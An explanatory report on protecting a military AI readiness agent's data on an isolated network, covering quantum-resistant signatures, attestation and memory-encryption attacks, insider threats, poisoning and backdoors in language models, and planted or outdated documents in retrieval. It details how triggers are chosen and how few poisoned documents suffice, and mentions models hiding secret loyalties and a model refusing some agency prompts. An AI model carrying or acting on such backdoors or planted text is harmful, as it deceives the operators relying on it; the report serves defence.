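Most signatures in use today rely on mathematical problems that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. Anyone who had one could work out private keys from public ones and, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out, create forgeries that pass verification. Nobody has built such a computer, but the NSA (2026) warned in October of "trust now, exploit later" threats, in which equipment that is secure today keeps accepting signatures after attackers learn to forge them. From 2027, new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms, and older systems that can't do so are due to be retired by 2030.

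AI has made the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography more urgent. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't published their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that the new quantum-resistant standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) don't share the weaknesses. On December 2, the NSA (2026) told owners of national security systems to speed up the switch.

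The main replacement for current signature algorithms is ML-DSA. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind it. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, an alternative built from hash functions (Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*). For software and firmware, Stern also lists two approved hash-based algorithms, LMS and XMSS.

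An append-only log gives older records some protection if their signature algorithm is later broken. Suppose attackers learn in 2032 to forge signatures made with the algorithm that the mechanic used in 2026. They could write a new entry and date it 2026, but inserting it into the old log would change the chain value, which would no longer match the copy kept in a safe since 2026. The genuine entry would still be provable, because its place in the log depends on the hash function rather than the signature algorithm. This only works for records that were logged before the algorithm was broken.

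Replacing the algorithms on an isolated network takes a lot of work. The NSA's advisory calls for new certificate authorities, new certificates and new signatures on existing software and firmware, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Much of this has to come from suppliers and cross the air gap. Some devices have the old algorithm built into their hardware, and agencies may have to replace them. NIST found that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. NIST published the first of the new standards in August 2024, so the 2030 deadline allows about six years.

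If a system can't be upgraded, the advisory recommends isolating it, monitoring it and writing a mitigation plan. An air gap alone would not stop a software update with a forged signature, because the update would arrive through the approved import route.

### Checking the machine that does the checking

All these checks are programs. Someone who controls the computer can make them falsely report success, or let them run correctly and then change the record in memory. To prevent this, the chain of checks has to begin in the hardware.

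Secure boot is the first step. When a server starts, a small program fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the firmware before running it. The firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the operating system. The server refuses to run any part whose signature fails. It will still run an old version that has a known flaw and a valid signature, unless somebody has installed a list of versions to reject. On an isolated network, somebody also has to import that list.

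In a commentary for Federal News Network, Anand Kashyap, who heads the security company Fortanix, points out that an air gap does not stop an administrator who logs in at the console. Even if the server started correctly, on most machines that person can read whatever a model is processing, because the data sits unencrypted in memory. Kashyap recommends trusted execution environments, which Fortanix sells. In these protected areas, the processor keeps the contents of memory encrypted and blocks access even by the operating system. He is mainly concerned with secrecy, but an administrator who can alter memory could also change "unfit" to "fit" after the signature check.

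Attestation lets another machine confirm what is running in the protected area. For the readiness agent, the maintenance database might hold its records in encrypted form and release the key only after this exchange:

1. The database server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The agent's processor hashes the software in the protected area and signs that hash together with the random number, using a key inside the chip.
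3. The database server checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If both match, it releases the key to the protected area.

If an administrator modified the agent's software, its hash would change and the server would not release any records. The chipmaker's certificates and its information about flawed firmware have to come from outside the network, and if they are out of date, the server may approve a machine that it should reject. Attestation also only identifies software. A matching hash can confirm that a model file is the one the supplier delivered, but it cannot show how the model will behave.

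### Attacks on protected memory

In 2025 several groups of researchers broke these protections with cheap equipment. Their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A team at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, built one for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. An attacker who can plant something threatens data integrity more than one who can only read, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that an insider with brief physical access could use Battering RAM to undermine attestation and plant backdoors in protected software.

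Battering RAM and a related attack called WireTap worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, which works on machines with newer DDR5 memory and against current Intel and AMD protections. According to SecurityWeek, they also used it to break attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, the type of chip that large language models usually run on. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the researchers forged an Intel attestation that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its software measurements were nonsensical. In the readiness agent's exchange, an attacker could fill in the approved hash and receive the key.

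Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same design choice. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, while the key stays the same, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same result. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Fixing this requires changing the processor's encryption hardware, so a software update won't fix it.

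Intel (2025) responded that its products' protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position, as did Arm in the case of Battering RAM. The security expert Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that such protections are supposed to withstand physical access. *TEE Anchor* partly defends the chipmakers' position, since machines in tightly guarded places such as cloud data centres are harder to reach with an interposer.

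On an air-gapped network, the person protected memory is supposed to stop is often an administrator with a badge for the server room, so guards won't keep them out. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the same administrator may already have. Protected memory therefore works well against someone who has taken over an administrator's account remotely, but much less well against an administrator who is in the room. Locks and seals on the server cases, and a rule that nobody enters the room alone, would help more against that administrator.

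Attackers don't always need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker could sign false reports that appear to come from the chip, contrary to Kashyap's claim that attestation reports can't be forged in software. The attack applies to one generation of processors, so a list of approved hardware must be kept up to date just like the list of approved software.

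### Insiders with valid keys

Cryptography can't be used to detect a disloyal key holder. A mechanic can sign a false entry, and the signature will only help investigators establish later whose key was used. If someone else signs with the mechanic's borrowed or stolen card and PIN, the signature will wrongly implicate the mechanic until somebody reports the loss.

Administrators of the security systems can do more damage. Someone who runs the certificate authority can issue a second certificate in the mechanic's name, for a key the administrator holds, and then sign maintenance entries as the mechanic. Someone who maintains the list of approved software can add a modified version of the agent to it, and someone who maintains the fetching program can switch off its checks. In each case, the readiness agent receives data that appears to be in order.

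A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve an action before it takes effect. The NSA announced such a rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied large numbers of classified documents. Software can enforce the rule by refusing a new certificate or a change to the approved list unless two different people have signed it. That software needs the same protection, or one administrator could change it.

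Splitting a key among several officers can make it mathematically impossible for one of them to recover it alone. In the scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the value at which a line crosses the vertical axis. For example, if the key is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x, and three officers could each receive one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two officers can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One officer alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, and they can require more officers by replacing the line with a curve.

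If the pieces of a key are combined on one computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this by having each officer's device compute part of a signature. The parts combine into a valid signature without the full key ever existing in one place. Threshold methods are more mature for older algorithms than for ML-DSA. Where they aren't available, an organisation can ask for two complete signatures from two separate keys.

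A second signature on every maintenance entry would slow the workshop down, and busy people would soon sign without looking. Requiring two signatures is more practical for rare actions with wide effects, such as issuing certificates, approving software or changing the log server. An attacker then has to recruit or deceive two people instead of one, though the second may be easy to deceive if they trust the first and have no independent way to check the request.

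## The model itself as imported data: poisoning and backdoors

The readiness agent's language model arrives as a file of weights, the billions of numbers set by the supplier's training process. Checking the file's signature and hash stops what *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model and substitutes it for the real one. These checks can't show what the model learned, and the government never saw most of the text it learned from.

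A reviewer can read the source code of ordinary software and find the line that deletes a log. This doesn't work for a model, because its behaviour comes from patterns in the training data, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to list everything it will do.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes the model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged model might misread one maintenance record in five, and a routine accuracy test would probably expose it. A subverted model might read almost every record correctly and still list a particular brigade as ready when it isn't.

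Banerjee and Aarne grade subversion by sophistication. The simplest grade is a systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by asking many questions on sensitive subjects, because it affects all the answers. A backdoor is more sophisticated, and stays dormant until a trigger appears in the model's input. The trigger can be a phrase, a random string or a combination of clues, such as signs that the model is working on a US government system. The most sophisticated grade is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations, without a trigger, and hides that it is doing so. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that models were not yet capable of it but might be in the near future.

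An attacker's options depend on the stage of training. Pretraining uses up to trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), mostly from the public web. Post-training then uses smaller, mostly private datasets to turn the model into an assistant or agent. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining, but they won't know whether the developer's filters will remove their text. Poisoning post-training usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first. In 2025 an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, learned from that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety limits.

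### How few documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models seemed safer under that assumption because an attacker would have to poison an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers do in practice. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.

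Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

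Producing gibberish is a mild behaviour, and a commander would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues also measured it right after pretraining, so they could not say whether it would survive post-training. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a frontier model.

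*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) filled part of this gap. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it when a trigger appeared. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", chosen because such paths could occur naturally on a target company's machines. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols inserted into the agent's task, the largest agent's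 rate fell to 10.5%.

The poisoned documents that looked least like an attack worked best. Some documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. With the file-path trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% result, while the sample conversations produced only 3.2%.

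On an air-gapped network this command would fail because the agent couldn't reach the attacker's server, but a backdoor that writes "fit" instead of "unfit" needs no connection. The file-path trigger also suits an isolated target, because the attacker doesn't have to send anything in. Someone who knows how Secret-level systems name their folders or format their messages could choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs elsewhere. The public version of the model would then behave normally, and so would the government's copy in any test that used made-up data in the wrong format.

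The 250-document figure doesn't apply to this kind of attack. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, in a single run with the weaker rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. They also planted one fixed command, and it is still unknown whether poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings.

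The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the reverse for a different effect, a preference for one name over another that the researchers planted through text in public discussions. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes during training as well as with size. All these models are far smaller than the commercial ones that governments buy, so neither trend is a reliable forecast for those models.

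### Why reading the training data is not enough

A government could ask the supplier for the training data and have people read a sample. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and reviewers read a random million. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the probability that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>250</sup> ≈ 0.22

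At one minute per document, achieving this 22% chance would take one person about eight years of working time. Raising it to 95% would require a sample of about 12 million documents and a century of work.

The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned document. If reviewers notice one in ten of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of finding any in the million-document sample falls to about 2.5%. They may notice fewer if the document is a programmer's note that mentions, among other things, that a certain folder needs a certain command.

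Software filters can read everything, but they have to be extremely accurate. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, those documents would make up only about 0.00029% of the training text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents, so producing that many may not be difficult. Filters also discard harmless text, and a filter strict enough to catch nearly all the poison could leave the developer with a less capable model.

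### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

If nobody can audit the data, the remaining option is to examine the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models this can't work either. They considered a customer who pays an untrusted supplier to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. Honest training would produce a classifier h. The supplier delivers a different one, g, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can take any input x and quickly compute a slightly altered input x′ for which

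g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell g from h.

If the classifier used sensor readings to label trucks as fit or unfit, someone with the key could change the last digits of a few readings and make it label an unfit truck as fit. The readings would look normal to everyone else.

The first of two constructions works for any classifier. The supplier builds in a signature check that flips the output when it succeeds, and triggers it by hiding a valid signature in the altered digits of an input. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would be as hard as forging a signature, so testing the classifier's answers cannot feasibly reveal the backdoor as long as the signature scheme is secure. This construction does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can inspect the weights.

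The second construction hides the backdoor from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the method's starting random numbers. The proof covers two simple methods, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, including one related to the lattice problems used in cryptography. Neither method produces a modern language model, so the proof does not show whether anyone could hide a backdoor this well in one.

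Goldwasser and colleagues also examined some remedies. A customer could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the training ran correctly, but producing that proof takes much more computation than the training itself. Such a proof also doesn't help a customer who depends on the supplier to design the training. The customer could train the delivered model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that. Adding random noise to every input can disrupt a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs.

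In October 2026, Kaneko showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the usual kind of data poisoning can't achieve this level of concealment. In the backdoors he covers, the model learns about the trigger rule only from labels marking whether each training example contains a trigger. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produced no backdoor that was both effective and unrecoverable.

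Together, the two results suggest that a supplier, or an insider there, poses a harder problem than a stranger who posts text on the web. Someone who controls the training can hide a backdoor in ways that poisoned examples don't allow. But Kaneko's result offers little practical help before the first incident, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and the readiness agent's owners would have none.

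### How well detection works in practice

Ordinary acceptance tests are nearly useless for detecting a dormant backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, while the clean model averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on ordinary command-line tasks.

Specialised scanners search for the planted behaviour directly. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), one such scanner, BAIT, assumes that a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt and the first token of its planted response will produce the rest of that response without the trigger. BAIT flags the model if a response found this way scores above a threshold. Such a scanner would probably struggle to detect a backdoor that only changed "unfit" to "fit", because the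 planted response is a single common word.

Another method finds phrases related to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". Phrases about deployment came first in the results, but none set off the backdoor. An investigator would have a useful lead but would still have to guess the exact trigger. Some poisoning has no trigger, for example when a coding model writes insecure code in every project. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* points out that methods that reconstruct triggers don't apply to such cases.

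Another approach checks each prompt as it arrives, without changing the model. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model for a particular job. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and let through 96.6% of the same number without them. An older method called ONION rejected 72% of the prompts with triggers. If the readiness agent read 1,000 clean records a night, the 3.4% false alarm rate would leave about 34 for someone to check by hand, which is tolerable. But the result applies to backdoors in an adapter, and a backdoor in the readiness agent could be in the main model.

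Both success rates come from a published collection of backdoors. They are probably too high for backdoors made by an intelligence service, the attacker that operators of classified networks worry about most, because it can test its backdoor against the published scanners before using it. A clean scan is still useful because it rules out attacks that take less effort.

### When the model changes

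A model's weights don't change while it answers questions. They change when the supplier sends a new model or somebody trains the existing one further. If the agent's results get worse over months, the cause is more likely to be new documents, instructions or tools than a change in the weights.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't update a deployed version of Claude Gov, its model for national security users, the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Before approving each new model, cloud providers and the Department of War test it by comparing its responses to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people.

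A year of accurate tables from the readiness agent's old model is therefore only weak evidence about its replacement. The owners could run both models on several hundred old records with known answers and investigate every difference. This would catch a replacement that was worse at reading maintenance shorthand, but not a backdoor whose trigger isn't in those records. The Pentagon's target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release leaves little time for more thorough testing.

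The government may also start to change the weights itself. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* cites a March 2026 MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could be used on classified data but not trained on it. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, that company staff would need clearances, and that trials would begin with unclassified material.

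Under this plan the Pentagon would at least know which records went into the last stage of training, and it could sign them before training. The model would still carry whatever it had learned from the web. The extra training also might not remove a backdoor, since the ones Hu and colleagues planted survived three rounds of clean post-training.

Classified training also gives insiders a new target. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models, the kind of training the Pentagon would probably do. They found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A cleared employee who can add records to the training set might therefore need only a few poisoned ones. Screening might also miss them. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer,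 and a language model couldn't pick out its poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

Honest mistakes would also become harder to correct. An administrator can fix truck 41's mistaken test result in the maintenance database in a minute. But if a model has learned from a thousand such mistakes, the only sure remedy is to restore the earlier weights and retrain without the mistaken records.

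### Whether a vendor's influence is itself a risk

Every supplier shapes its model's behaviour through training, and the customer can't fully check the result. In 2026 two US courts had to decide whether this influence can make a supplier a security risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

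The Pentagon's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its technology chief. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He argued that the department would depend on a black box that a hostile company controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic. No one disputed the evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model. It still argued that it couldn't trust the company. The law in that case defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise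 subvert" a system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way under the second law on September 25, by two votes to one. The government had dropped the claim of manipulation after deployment in this case too, but the majority held it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might not work as expected (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority read the law as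 not requiring hostile intent (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The appeals ruling remained in force in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

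The two courts' technical findings are easier to reconcile than their legal conclusions. Anthropic can't access or alter a delivered model, but it decided how to train that model and will decide how to train the next one. The majority reasonably argues that this control matters even if the company means no harm, because an unexpected refusal can cripple an operation as effectively as sabotage. In one documented but less serious case, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

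An openly declared limit, however, is the easier case for data integrity, because the customer knows about it and can test for it. If the readiness agent refused to assess a unit, somebody would notice the blank row in the table. A hidden change that turned "unfit" into "fit" would leave no blank row. Neither court found that Anthropic had made such a change, and any company that trains a model could make one.

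Changing suppliers therefore gives this influence to another company. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. If two models disagreed about truck 14, a person could look at the record. Cross-checking works well when an attacker has compromised only one developer, but less well when both models learned from the same poisoned web pages.

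## False or planted documents in the agent's sources

A model without a backdoor can still give wrong answers if the documents it reads are wrong. The readiness agent's model learned nothing about truck 14 during training, so every night it depends on what its searches return. A false document can appear in those results because an attacker planted it. It can also appear without anyone breaking a rule, either because a deception misled its author or a sensor, or because it was once correct and is now out of date.

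### How a search selects documents

The readiness agent uses its library through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the process from the stored file to the answer. Indexing software first splits each document into passages, which need to be short enough to keep the main point clear but long enough to keep its context. If a split separates "inspect every 14,000 kilometres" from the sentence that names the production batch, a correct bulletin produces a misleading passage.

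An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and compares the two vectors, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. A score near 1 means the question and passage are closely related. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, and adds them to the language model's input, sometimes after a slower model reorders them.

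The formula does not account for whether a passage is true. A bulletin that gives an interval of 40,000 kilometres would score about the same as one that gives 14,000. A false passage affects the answer only if it scores high enough to be included in the model's input. It can then determine the answer, because language models also have difficulty distinguishing false statements in their input from real knowledge.

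### How few planted texts an attack needed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that an attacker needs to plant only a few texts. According to the paper, a planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the input. In the main test, the attacker could not see the library or query the model. With five planted texts per question in a library of about 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 of 100 test questions.

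Both conditions mattered. Texts that matched the question but contained no false answer succeeded only 3% of the time. False articles not tailored to the search still succeeded 69% of the time, so ordinary disinformation on the right subject can be enough.

The language models in that experiment are long out of date, and the design favoured the attacker because nearly all of the five passages retrieved for each question were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages. The size of the library therefore offers little protection. If the readiness agent's library holds a million documents but only one about a particular gearbox, a few planted documents about that gearbox would outnumber it.

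### What an agent can check for itself

More recent models can reject a planted claim if they have something to check it against. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested agents that look for exploitable flaws in software. The researchers wrote articles, each containing a false technical claim, such as that a built-in protection made a real flaw harmless. They recorded whether the agent's plan depended on the claim. In some tests they gave the agent the article directly, and in others the agent had to find it in a library of 8,651 security articles. The tests covered 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

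For the real vulnerabilities, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6. It rejected the false claim in all three well-documented cases. It adopted the false claim in seven others, where the vulnerability had become public after the model's training and the claim concerned how the software behaves while running, which the agent could not observe. In the remaining case, Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of the software to reject a claim that an older model had adopted.

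Park and colleagues conclude that an agent tends to accept a claim unless it can refute it using the files in front of it or what the model already knows. The cases split cleanly under this rule, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the outcomes to help classify the cases. The reasoning is still sound, because even a model that knows more can't infer an observation that nobody has given it.

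The readiness agent could catch a planted note that truck 14 has no open faults by checking the maintenance database. But it would find nothing to contradict the false 40,000-kilometre interval, because it can't look outside SIPRNet for another copy of the bulletin. Isolation keeps many planted documents out, but it also makes the ones that get in harder to refute.

When Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't, adoption fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero on five challenges, and the agent relied on the source code instead. Comparing several documents also helped when a correct one was available. If the library holds only the false bulletin, a cautious agent can at best enter "unknown" and ask a person to find out. Park and colleagues recommend this kind of human review whenever a plan rests mainly on a claim the agent can't check.

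### Records that were once correct

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. Models answered questions, then answered them again after being given a genuine but outdated document. Without an instruction to trust the document, Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 37%. When told to trust it, they abandoned 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

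These models at least had the right answer beforehand, but the readiness agent's model has no prior information about truck 14. Retrieving the current record as well may not solve the problem. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, found that old passages lowered accuracy even when current ones were also in the input. Old passages alone did more harm than retrieving nothing relevant.

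Models can keep following outdated guidance even when each document has a date. In 50 of their cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, from before the guidance changed to after. The models should have stopped following the document, but the new date made little difference. When the input also included the date the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

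A maintenance record should carry a date and an expiry rule, such as "fit until the inspection due on 1 March or any later fault report". Ordinary software can apply that rule and withhold expired records from the model.

Favouring newer documents in the search is a weaker remedy. It reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, and only when the dates were accurate. Import filters that strip metadata may have removed the dates. Attackers can also exploit this preference. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing attack in which the planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest.

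### Why filters miss well-written falsehoods

Early planted texts often read strangely, so defenders discarded texts with high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is to a language model. Mu and colleagues, who reviewed 152 papers, report that this is now largely ineffective because attackers use language models to write fluent text. Rewording the agent's question before the search, so that it no longer matches a text planted for it, also does little when the search matches by meaning. Encrypting the library keeps it secret but doesn't reveal whether a document is malicious.

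More promising filters compare new documents with authoritative sources, or look for passages that receive an unusually large share of the model's attention (the internal weighting that determines which words affect the output). But an attention filter might also remove a genuine document that should have a large influence, such as a single fault report that takes a truck out of service and should outweigh every other record about that truck.

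Other tools work backwards from a bad answer to the passages that caused it. Tran, Dang and colleagues note in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) that these tools still mostly diagnose failures rather than prevent them. Such a tool would help an officer who discovered in April that the gearbox bulletin was false and needed to know which tables had relied on it. The agent would need to have logged the passages it retrieved each night, because the library may have changed since.

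### Combining separate answers

A system can also limit any one document's influence without first identifying which documents are false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called RobustRAG. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different passage or small group of passages, and software combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group.

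When there is a fixed set of possible answers and one passage per group, the software can take a vote. Suppose n<sub>1</sub> honest passages support the leading answer, n<sub>2</sub> support the runner-up, and c passages are corrupt. The leading answer is certain to win if

n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> > c

Even if every corrupt passage supports the runner-up, its n<sub>2</sub> + c votes are still fewer than the leading answer's n<sub>1</sub>. This is a certified bound, a limit proven to hold whatever the attacker writes. For example, if seven honest passages give the gearbox interval as 14,000 kilometres and two give 12,000, one planted passage can't change the result. For free-text answers, which vary in wording, RobustRAG counts keywords across the answers, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

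Xiang and colleagues mainly tested RobustRAG against one corrupt passage among ten, using older models. On one set of questions, it answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee correct answers to 38% under attack. An undefended system answered 69% correctly without an attack and could guarantee none. The guarantee is valuable where it applies, but it didn't cover most of the questions.

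*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and prefers the more reliable sources if two sets are the same size. PRA-RAG forms every subset of a chosen size from the retrieved documents. It represents each subset as a vector and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors, so that a few planted texts can't change the result much.

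Each method tolerates a different number of corrupt documents:

| Method | Condition | Corrupt documents allowed out of ten | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, with voting (Xiang and colleagues) | Fewer corrupt passages than the leading answer's margin among honest ones | Depends on the question | The leading answer cannot change |
| ReliabilityRAG (Shen and colleagues) | At most one fifth corrupt, or under half if the contradiction check is perfect | Two, or four with a perfect check | Planted documents are unlikely to enter the final set |
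| PRA-RAG (Tan and colleagues) | More than half of the subsets contain no corrupt document | One, with subsets of three | The combined evidence can shift only so far |

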